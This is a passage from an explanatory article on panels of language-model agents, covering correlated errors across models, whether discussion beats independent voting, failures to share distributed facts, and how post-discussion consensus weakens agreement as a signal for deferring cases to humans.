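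Models' wrong answers can match even more often on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

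Repeated runs of one model have even more in common than runs of different models do. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant wrote their own prompts and asked each question 50 times. In 77 per cent of the recorded cases on the GPQA science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its runs. That answer was wrong in 48 per cent of these high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, it was wrong 36 per cent of the time.

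So the larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. Different prompts did not remove the problem, since on 28 per cent of the questions the model was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them. Part of its consistency came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions in the list. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the questions are hard, so the 48 per cent figure should not be applied to current models on easier work. More generally, a model can give the same wrong answer almost every time, and in that case taking a vote among its repeated answers will not reveal the error.

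The most recent large test used stronger models on a task closer to professional judgement. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different developers review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', and their combined reviews missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

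Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports another result from the study, in which nine models read the reviews of each paper and decided whether to accept it. All nine opposed the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 per cent when they read human ones. Some difference is expected because the conferences had based their decisions on the human reviews. Human reviewers can also be wrong, and the main count of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. The study therefore shows that the models share a view of papers that differs from the human one, but it does not show that the models are wrong.

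### Hard questions or similar models

One objection to all these measurements is that agents may fail together because some questions are hard, rather than because the agents think alike. Programs written separately by different people can also fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of engineers' hope that such programs would make different mistakes, so that a vote among them would remove nearly all errors. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version ran on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Because the versions were written separately, the common cause had to lie in the problem itself or in how people approach it.

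Difficulty alone can have this effect. Suppose half of the cases are hard, and each of three agents is wrong on 2 per cent of easy cases and 18 per cent of hard ones, for an overall error rate of 10 per cent. Even if their errors are independent within each group, all three are wrong in (0.02³ + 0.18³) ÷ 2 = 0.29 per cent of cases, about three times the rate in the independent panel. More votes would still help here, though, because each agent is right on 82 per cent of the hard cases.

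*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a briefing published by the website Future Shock, supports the objection. Across 395 models, a measure of how much their failures overlapped had a median of 0.498. After adjustment for question difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. In a new test of ten models, a small dependence of 0.068 remained. But the adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If a misconception common to most models makes them fail on a question, the adjustment counts the question as difficult and removes the misconception's effect from the result.

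Kohli measured difficulty independently of the models, by how much the 100 people disagreed about each item. If the nine models had voted independently at each level of difficulty, their majority should have been right about 94 per cent of the time, 22 points more than it was. Difficulty for people explained only 7 per cent of that gap, or 13.5 per cent when the items were divided more finely. The two studies used different tasks, but their results are compatible and suggest that many shared failures occur on questions that are hard for language models but not especially hard for people.

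Matching wrong answers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures separately how often two models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do, because a question's difficulty directly affects how often both fail. Difficulty alone does not explain why two models choose the same one of nine wrong options, but a question with one very tempting wrong option might mislead people and models alike.

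A given all-wrong rate does the same damage to someone acting on agreement whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If one developer's models misread a certain log format, a model from another developer may catch the error. If language models in general find a case hard, adding an engineer or a physical test is better than adding a fourth model. If all the agents receive readings from the same broken sensor, changing the models will not help.

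### Accuracy before variety

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effects of accuracy and variety. If two agents have error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

*p₁p₂* + ρ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If two agents from the same developer are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 4.2 per cent of cases. Replacing one with an equally accurate agent from another developer might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint error rate to 3.3 per cent. Replacing the same agent with one from the original developer that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would lower the joint error rate to 2.9 per cent, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

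The two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open-weight models, which used small classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8 per cent of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. With another kind, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so choosing the right pair mattered far more than choosing different families.

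Weaker agents can also make a majority vote less accurate. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models and compared each trio's majority with its best member. On MMLU-Pro, the majority was 10 points less accurate on average, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Variety did help among models of similar accuracy, where three different models beat three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points on average.

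A designer should therefore start with the most accurate agents for the task, then, among those of similar accuracy, choose ones that fail on different cases. If the system acts only on consensus, adding a weaker agent cannot cause new wrong actions, because it can only withhold its agreement, but it may block many correct ones. Selection also has limits. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, and none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

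### Measuring a panel

The measurement needs cases from the system's own work with answers that do not come from the agents, such as an engineer's findings.

1. **Fix the panel.** Record the exact models, instructions, tools and evidence each agent receives, since a change to any of them can change the shared errors.

2. **Divide the cases.** Use one set to choose the agents and a fresh set to measure the panel. If the designer picks the trio with the fewest shared errors out of hundreds, some of its apparent advantage is luck.

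3. **Collect independent votes.** Store each agent's own answer as well as the merged result. Without the separate answers, nobody can later work out what a different panel would have done.

4. **Count the outcomes separately.** The useful counts are each agent's errors, the cases on which all agents were wrong, the cases of wrong consensus, and the wrong majorities. Divide the cases of wrong consensus by the number of unanimous answers, because that is the error rate of a system that acts on consensus.

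5. **Read every case of wrong consensus.** Some will turn out to be errors in the labels. The rest may have a visible common cause, such as a recent change to a neighbouring device.

6. **Calculate the highest plausible rate.** If 1 per cent of unanimous answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only 5 per cent of the time. So 300 unanimous answers without an error are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent takes about 60 such answers, and ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If three of 300 are wrong, the estimate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9.

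7. **Test replacements on the same cases.** For each candidate agent, count how many cases of wrong consensus it would have broken and how many correct ones it would have blocked.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no labels. They ask each agent about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two agents each accept both claims, they must both have accepted a false one, whichever it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the two agents' rate of shared error. The check can prove that a panel has shared errors but can't rule them out, because two agents that accept the same false claim and reject its opposite will pass.

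The designer should repeat the measurement whenever a developer updates one of the models or the mix of cases changes.

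## Deciding whether the agents should discuss before they vote

After measuring a panel's independent votes, a designer next decides whether to let the agents read each other's answers before the system counts them. Advocates of discussion point out that a vote doesn't take reasons into account. In a discussion, an agent may correct a mistake when another agent points it out, agents that know different facts can combine them, and an agent that hears two conflicting explanations can work out which better fits the evidence.

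*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on research showing that human groups tend to decide better when members start from varied views and tell each other how sure they are. Copies of one language model usually do neither when they discuss a question.

### Separating discussion from voting

A panel that discusses a question and then votes may beat a single agent only because it votes. To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, Choi, Zhu and Li (*Debate or Vote*, 2025) gave five copies of a small model the same questions and recorded the majority answer before discussion and after two, three and five rounds. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, across seven sets of questions for the version in which every agent read all the others' answers.

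| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority of independent votes | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Majority after two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Majority after five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On arithmetic, the majority of the Qwen panel's independent votes was right 99 per cent of the time, and two rounds of discussion reduced this to 76 per cent. On common-sense questions, discussion raised accuracy from 83.0 to 85.7 per cent. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and discussion were almost equally accurate on school mathematics, at 94.3 and 94.0 per cent.

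### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about a simplified agent that responds only to the number of votes for each answer.

1. Each agent holds a count for every possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. This probability is its belief in the right answer, *p*.

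2. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent it has heard give that answer, including itself.

3. If its counts add up to *A*, and *c* of the *n* agents it hears are right, its new belief is (*Ap* + *c*) ÷ (*A* + *n*).

4. Suppose the average belief of the agents it hears equals its own. This is the theorem's symmetry condition. The expected value of *c* is then *np*, so the expected new belief is (*Ap* + *np*) ÷ (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

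A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, since the average change from each bet is zero.

Suppose three identical agents each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and all read each other's first answers.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's new belief |
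|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.750 |

Averaging the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.600, exactly the belief the agents started with. Some discussions move the panel closer to the truth and others move it further away, and the two effects cancel out.

The theorem concerns each agent's belief, but discussion can still change the accuracy of the panel's vote. In this example, the majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time before discussion and 64.2 per cent after one round. All three agents have now heard the same answers, so the same chance errors affect all their new votes. If the starting counts were 2 and 3 instead, so that the agents were usually wrong, discussion would raise the vote's accuracy slightly, from 35.2 to 35.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues overstate the theorem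 when they describe it as proof that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation.

It also does not explain the large loss on arithmetic. Single agents were right 81 per cent of the time on these problems, so the panel should have scored about 81 per cent even if discussion had made all five agents identical. Its accuracy was 76 per cent after two rounds and 67 per cent after three, so discussion probably led agents to abandon correct answers.

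The symmetry condition holds when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail when agents read only some of the others. If three agents stand in a line and each reads only its neighbours, the middle one reads more answers than the two at the ends, and their beliefs diverge. Choi and colleagues found a similar result for the combined belief of a panel of different agents that all read each other, so mixing models does not by itself make discussion useful.

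The theorem's most important assumption is that agents count each other's answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that reports when the router's losses began then has as much influence as one that says "failing part" without giving a reason. Advocates of discussion expect agents to treat these two messages differently, so the question is whether real agents do.

### What can make discussion help

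One way to avoid the theorem's result is to give more weight to agents that are more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues prove that if agents weight answers by confidence, and confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. In the three-agent example, one round would raise the expected belief from 0.60 to 0.66 if every right answer counted double, but lower it to 0.53 if every wrong answer did. Weighting by confidence therefore helps only if confidence tracks correctness, and it often did not in the polling experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

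Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use the other agents' confidence when revising their answers. To make the starting answers more varied, they also sampled ten answers to each question and began the discussion with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 per cent.

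With both changes, discussion beat a majority vote on all eight tests with both models, by between 0.2 and 7.1 points. The training may account for part of the gain, because a version trained to pick the best answer without the reward for accurate confidence came close on some tests. Variety alone was less reliable, and on a broad set of knowledge questions it left both models less accurate than a majority vote. Selecting varied answers also discards the repeats, and a vote relies on how often each answer is repeated.

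A right answer in the starting set is useful only if the other agents can recognise it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the effect of discussion into cases that it repairs and cases that it damages:

gain over voting = minority answers recovered + right answers newly found − right majorities lost

Suppose that before discussion the majority is right in 70 of 100 cases, only a minority has the right answer in 15, and no agent has it in the other 15. If discussion recovers 6 of the minority answers, finds one new answer and makes 5 of the 70 correct majorities wrong, the panel gets two more cases right. If it makes 8 of them wrong, the panel gets one fewer right. Even a low rate of damage can outweigh the gains, because there are many more correct majorities to spoil than minority answers to recover.

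In the main experiments, four agents based on Qwen3-4B or OLMo-3-7B discussed questions for up to five rounds. To test whether the agents responded to reasons, the team removed every stated answer from other agents' arguments, then showed an agent either a correct argument or a wrong one of equal length. The correct argument left the agent more favourable to the right answer in all four combinations of model and test. This is good evidence that these models respond to the content of an argument, not just to how many agents support an answer.

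The effect on final accuracy was smaller and less consistent. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary discussion averaged 74.8 per cent over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6 for a vote among 20 samples, but the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8 without 60 questions on moral reasoning. With OLMo on MATH-500, discussion lowered accuracy in all four panels tested, even though there were correct minority answers to recover. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not claim that discussion is generally better than voting.

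A system could also save discussion for the cases where it is most likely to help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares Choi's theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat voting if at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative. The two theorems do not contradict each other, because Hu's agents update on what an answer implies about the underlying problem, whereas Choi's only count votes.

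In the system that Yoa and colleagues built, one agent answers first. It consults other agents, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer show that it was unsure. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 80.0 per cent of the problems correctly alone, 86.4 per cent with a vote among seven samples, and 74.8 per cent when three agents always discussed. Yoa and colleagues' system reached 87.2 per cent while generating about a fifth as much text as the vote.

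This design's weakness is that nobody examines a confident mistake. In the team's data, about one in seven of the most confident answers was marked wrong. Some of those may be grading errors, since GPT-4.1-mini scored lower on MATH-500 than on a set of only the hardest problems. Still, if one agent confidently blames a failing part, the system would never consult the agent that knows about the change in settings.

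### Voting or consensus after a discussion

A designer who lets agents discuss must also decide how the discussion ends. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for reaching a decision, using three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three turns and then chose among the proposed solutions. Under the consensus rules, they revised a shared solution until enough of them agreed, which meant more than half under one rule and all three under another. Agents discussed under both kinds of rule, so the study does not compare discussion with independent votes.

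| Test | Type | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text) | reasoning | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | reasoning | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on knowledge tasks, while voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that repeated checking helps agents catch factual errors, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. Voting's advantage on reasoning is less general than the average implies, since the two kinds of rule performed equally well on StrategyQA and two-thirds of the average gain came from the murder mysteries. Consensus panels also had less discussion, stopping after 1.4 rounds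 on average, compared with 3.4 for voting panels.

Consensus did better on the SQuAD questions that have no answer in the text, and the stricter rules did best. A panel that must agree seems less likely to make up an answer, which matters for systems that act on the result.

The study also supports collecting independent answers before the agents discuss. By default, one agent proposed a solution and the others tended to refine it. When each agent had to write its own solution before reading the others', accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. Accuracy on the same test drifted slightly downwards as the number of discussion rounds before the vote rose from one to ten.

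### When the agents hold different facts

So far, every agent has had the same evidence. When the evidence is split between them, a vote may be useless however capable the agents are. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent is given the type of connector a customer ordered, out of two possible types, and another is given the type that arrived. If each type is equally likely, both agents correctly put the chance of a match at 50 per cent, and combining those two numbers cannot show whether the right connector arrived. The agents can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

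In the test of orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a program passed the facts themselves to one model, it was right in all 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three agents each read a separate, imperfect sensor on the same machine. Each sensor reading is evidence of the machine's state on its own, whereas a connector type is informative only when compared with the other one. The router case can resemble the connector case. If one agent has the time the losses began and another has the time someone changed the neighbour's settings, neither time indicates a cause until someone compares them.

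Groups have an even harder time reaching the right answer when the facts everyone knows point to the wrong one and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. According to *Consilience* (2026), Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile test in 1985, and a 2012 review of studies using it found that groups talked much more about facts they all knew than about facts only one member had. The review also found that these groups reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

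Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, where the school lacks privacy. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

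- the river is just below the bridge to West City;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town;
- a large fire is blocking that truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. An agent that knows only about the river has little reason to choose North Hill, and it does not know that the other agents have facts it lacks.

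Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The best groups, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. Further tests with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks show where the discussions failed:

| Condition | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Agents told that others may have different information | 36.7% |
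| Agents told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One agent told to dissent | 49.2% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed in the first round | 96.7% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they did not reliably share the facts they held, even when instructed to. Including one dissenter helped, though less than full disclosure did, and adding more dissenters made things worse. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although each of these sizes was tested on only a handful of tasks.

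Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, with 400 runs per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of runs, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. The other models' groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option and discussion did not correct the error. Even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts, which came close to 100 per cent.

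These tests probably overstate how well a single agent would do in practice. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts. Those facts also fit in a short list. Real evidence may be long, contradictory or partly false, and Anthropic separately found that agents can be too trusting when one of their sources lies.

### Vote, discuss or give one agent everything

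Independent voting is the sensible default when the agents all have the same evidence and their answers are easy to compare. It takes less computation than discussion, and in the experiments above it was usually about as accurate or better. A designer can test whether discussion helps by recording the votes before and after it on labelled cases, then counting how often it turns a correct minority answer into the majority answer and how often it overturns a correct majority. The votes from before discussion are worth keeping, because discussion can make agreement a weaker sign that an answer is right even when it makes the answers more accurate.

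If the evidence is split among the agents and a program can collect it, the program should do so, because asking the agents to share it is much less reliable. For the router, ordinary code can fetch the alarm times and the log of recent changes and give both to the agent that decides. The code should list each fact once and leave out how many agents reported it. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a model that decided from a group's collected facts gave extra weight to those marked as coming from many agents, although being widely known doesn't make a fact more likely to be true.

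Giving all the facts to one agent also has drawbacks. When Chu and Shen gave a model a compressed table of 1,024 entries, it found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, and it needed a larger reasoning budget to get all 25. With only one agent deciding, no other agent would catch its mistakes. If the cost is acceptable, the designer can instead give all the facts to every agent on the panel and have them vote independently.

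In the remaining cases, no agent can see everything, perhaps because the records belong to different companies or are too large to pass on. The agents then have to communicate, and they do better with specific questions than with an open debate. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had an error code and another had the manual. With a tight limit on message length, the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, and the panel was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the first agent sent its code before the other replied, the panel was right in all 100. But agents based on a smaller model, Gemma, left the code out of their question in 32 of 50 exchanges, so it is safer to have a program check that the question contains the code before passing it on.

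## Reading agreement before and after discussion

Discussion can make a panel's agreement a much weaker reason to act, even when the panel's accuracy stays the same. Suppose three agents get 80 of 100 cases right, both before and after they read each other's reasons. Before the discussion, most of their wrong answers come with a dissenting vote, which prompts the system to call an engineer. Afterwards, the dissenters have switched to the majority's answer, and the agents are unanimous on almost every case, including most of the ones they get wrong.

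### How well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones

The table fills in the numbers for this imaginary panel.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, agents unanimous | 70 | 78 |
| Right answers, agents split | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers, agents unanimous | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong answers, agents split | 12 | 2 |

Before discussion, a system that acts on consensus and defers the other cases decides 78 of the 100 cases itself, a coverage of 78 per cent. Eight of those 78 answers are wrong, so the error among answered cases (selective risk) is 10.3 per cent. After discussion, coverage rises to 96 per cent and selective risk to 18.8 per cent. Acting on every case would give an error of 20 per cent, so deferral after discussion reduces the error very little.

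Both figures depend on how much agreement the designer requires. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the signal without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right answer, counting a tie as half. On a scale from 0 to 100, a perfect warning signal scores 100 and a coin toss scores 50.

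The example contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. Before discussion, the wrong answer has less agreement in 12 × 70 = 840 of them, and the two tie in 8 × 70 + 12 × 10 = 680. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (840 + 340) ÷ 1,600, or 74 on the 100-point scale. The same calculation after discussion gives 54. A designer also needs the error rate among answered cases, because the AUROC does not depend on how common wrong answers are.

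### Medical questions before and after a shared report

Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured this effect on medical examination questions. Their system makes nine calls to a model for each question:

1. One call names three kinds of specialist suited to the question.
2. Three calls, one for each specialist, analyse the question separately and give an answer. These are the independent votes.
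3. One call summarises the three analyses in a report of three to five sentences.
4. In three more calls, each agent reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then keeps or changes its answer.
5. One call reads the three revised positions and gives the final answer.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the system with three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,272 four-option questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing examination, and 2,000 from a Vietnamese collection called VM14K. They recorded the votes at steps 2 and 4 and tested how well each set of votes predicted errors in the same final answer. A difference between the two AUROCs therefore can't come from a change in the answers.

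After discussion, consensus was more common but less accurate in all six combinations of model and question set. The AUROC of agreement fell from 62–69 to 54–57. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on MedQA, in per cent except for the AUROC.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with consensus | 81.2 | 96.8 |
| Consensus answers that were right | 89.9 | 84.5 |
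| Questions with wrong consensus | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| AUROC of agreement | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Error among answered cases at 80 per cent coverage | 10.2 | 15.5 |

Consensus rose by 15.6 points and wrong consensus by 6.8, so more than two-fifths of the net gain was agreement on a wrong answer. If the system had answered every question, its error rate would have been 16.7 per cent. A hospital that used the votes taken after discussion to send one question in five to a doctor would have reduced that only to 15.5 per cent, because nearly all the questions had the same perfect agreement score by then and the system would have had to choose more or less at random which to send.

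By accuracy alone, the discussion seems to do little harm. The majority of the first votes was right on 84.1 per cent of questions, and the final answer was right on 83.3 per cent. A plain vote among five samples from the same model, with no roles or discussion, reached 86.3 per cent with fewer calls.

### Why the warning disappears

The damage occurred because lone dissenters gave up right answers almost as often as wrong ones. When the first votes split two to one, the dissenter adopted the majority's answer in 63 to 78 per cent of cases if its own answer was wrong and in 59 to 72 per cent if it was right, depending on the model and question set.

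Unanimous final answers varied widely in reliability, depending on how far the agents had agreed at the start. On the MedQA questions where the three Qwen3-32B agents ended in consensus, the final answer was right 89.8 per cent of the time if they had all agreed from the start, 59.1 per cent if they had begun two to one, and 39.5 per cent if they had begun with three different answers.

These figures alone do not prove conformity. The report contained reasons as well as positions, so some dissenters who were right may have been persuaded by a wrong argument. But if agents had mainly responded to good reasons, dissenters who were right should have kept their positions much more often than those who were wrong.

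Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to separate the effect of convergence from the effect of dissenters yielding whether or not they were right. They regenerated the later votes on the two-to-one questions 200 times and left all other votes as recorded. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, the AUROC was between 54 and 57, about the same as with the real votes. When only wrong dissenters switched, often enough to produce about as much consensus, the AUROC was between 61 and 68, close to its level before the report.

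Qwen3-32B's results on MedQA show why it matters which dissenters give way. Of every 100 questions that began with a two-to-one split, the majority was right on about 60, the dissenter on 28 and nobody on 12. If three-quarters of dissenters give way, whether they are right or wrong, 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones become unanimous. If all 72 wrong dissenters give way and the 28 right ones hold out, 60 right answers and 12 wrong ones become unanimous, and the 28 questions on which only the dissenter is right stay visibly split.

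It is difficult to get this harmless kind of convergence by blocking bad revisions. As Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a revision does harm exactly when the answer it replaces was right, so a filter that separates harmful revisions from helpful ones has to know which first answers were right.

Hu tested how well models can tell when their first answers are right. Small open-weight models answered a question, saw how many other agents had chosen a different option, and answered again. In some runs they also saw how confident the other agents said they were, but they never saw arguments. Across six model families, the best signals, such as a model's stated confidence or the probabilities it gave its answer, identified right first answers with an AUROC between 64 and 89, where 50 is chance. A filter that caught about 95 per cent of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the helpful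 ones. The models' explanations for changing their answers were no help, since a classifier that used them scored 46.

An AUROC of 89 is still useful, and Hu's argument applies only to what a system can do with information it already has. In the router case, checking the log of recent changes would add new information and could show that the third agent was right. Hu also found that harmful revisions were about 2.2 times as common when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer as when they were divided.

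### Different models and fuller reasons

Two features of the medical system might explain its results. The agents were copies of one model, and they learned of each other's views only through a short report. Nguyen and colleagues changed each feature in turn on the Vietnamese questions. One variant used all three models as agents, and the other used three copies of Qwen3-32B that read each other's full analyses. Each cell gives the figure before and after the exchange.

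| | Standard system, Qwen3-32B | Three different models | Full analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, % of questions | 72.3 → 94.9 | 39.6 → 78.9 | 72.5 → 92.7 |
| Consensus answers right, % | 79.8 → 72.7 | 86.3 → 73.5 | 79.2 → 74.3 |
| Wrong consensus, % of questions | 14.6 → 25.9 | 5.4 → 20.9 | 15.1 → 23.8 |
| AUROC of agreement | 65.4 → 53.6 | 68.1 → 57.4 | 63.3 → 55.3 |

Before the exchange, the mixed panel reached consensus less often than the three copies did, but its consensus was more reliable. After the exchange, almost none of that advantage remained, and wrong consensus was nearly four times as common as before. Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy of its votes rose from 47.5 to 63.1 per cent, while that of the two larger models changed by less than a point. The small model improved by following the others, so its vote was no longer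 independent evidence.

Reading the full analyses reduced the inflation only slightly, and dissenters who were right still gave in about two-thirds of the time.

All of this evidence comes from examination questions, a single round of exchange, and models that were well behind the best of late 2026. Stronger models may be less likely to abandon correct answers. A designer can test this on labelled cases by comparing how often correct and incorrect dissenters switch answers.

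### Keeping the first votes

The simplest remedy is to store each agent's vote before that agent reads anything from the others, and to base deferral on those votes. This requires no extra model calls, because the system already generates the votes. In the medical study, a version that stopped after the first votes needed four calls instead of nine. On MedQA, it reached a wrong consensus on 5 to 11 per cent of questions, compared with 8 to 24 per cent for the full procedure.

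A designer who still wants discussion can limit it to cases where the first votes differ. When the system accepted a unanimous first vote and ran the remaining steps only after a split, its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure's, and it used 4.5 to 7 calls per question on average. Nguyen and colleagues also sampled five answers from one model and started a consultation only if fewer than four agreed. On MedQA, this was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than consulting on every question, but no more accurate than taking the most common of the five answers. Consultation was worth the extra calls in only one of the six combinations of model and question set, the smallest model on the Vietnamese questions, where it added two points.

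If agents disagree at first, the case should stay labelled as split even if they reach consensus after discussion. When Qwen3-32B agents first split two to one on a MedQA question, their final answer was right only 57.1 per cent of the time. In the router case, the system would record the initial two-to-one vote and send the engineer all three answers, including the one about the changed settings, whatever the agents agreed later. If a system has stored the votes from before and after discussion, a change in any agent's answer is also a useful warning. On MedQA, this signal had an AUROC of 64 to 67.

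First votes are better evidence than later ones, but they are not strong evidence. About one in ten of Qwen3-32B's unanimous first votes on MedQA were wrong, as were more than one in three of Llama-3.1-8B's on the Vietnamese questions.

### Consensus on meaningless options

Agents can reach consensus even when no answer is correct. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary options at random. One agent at a time then saw all the others' current choices and chose again, until each had done so about ten times. No prompt included an instruction to agree or to follow the majority.

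In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached consensus in all 20 runs. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, never did. For nearly every model, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose the first option:

*P* = ½(tanh(*βm*) + 1)

Here *m* is the first option's lead, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents favour it and 20 favour the other, *m* is 0.2. *β*, which the paper calls the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random. With the 30–20 split, at *β* = 1 it picks the first option about 60 per cent of the time, which matches the option's share of the group. At *β* = 3 it does so 77 per cent of the time, so a small lead tends to grow. Full consensus comes quickly only when *β* exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

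For most models, *β* fell as groups grew, which limits the size of group that can reach consensus. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. More capable models generally followed the majority more strongly, so a designer can't assume that better models will resist it.

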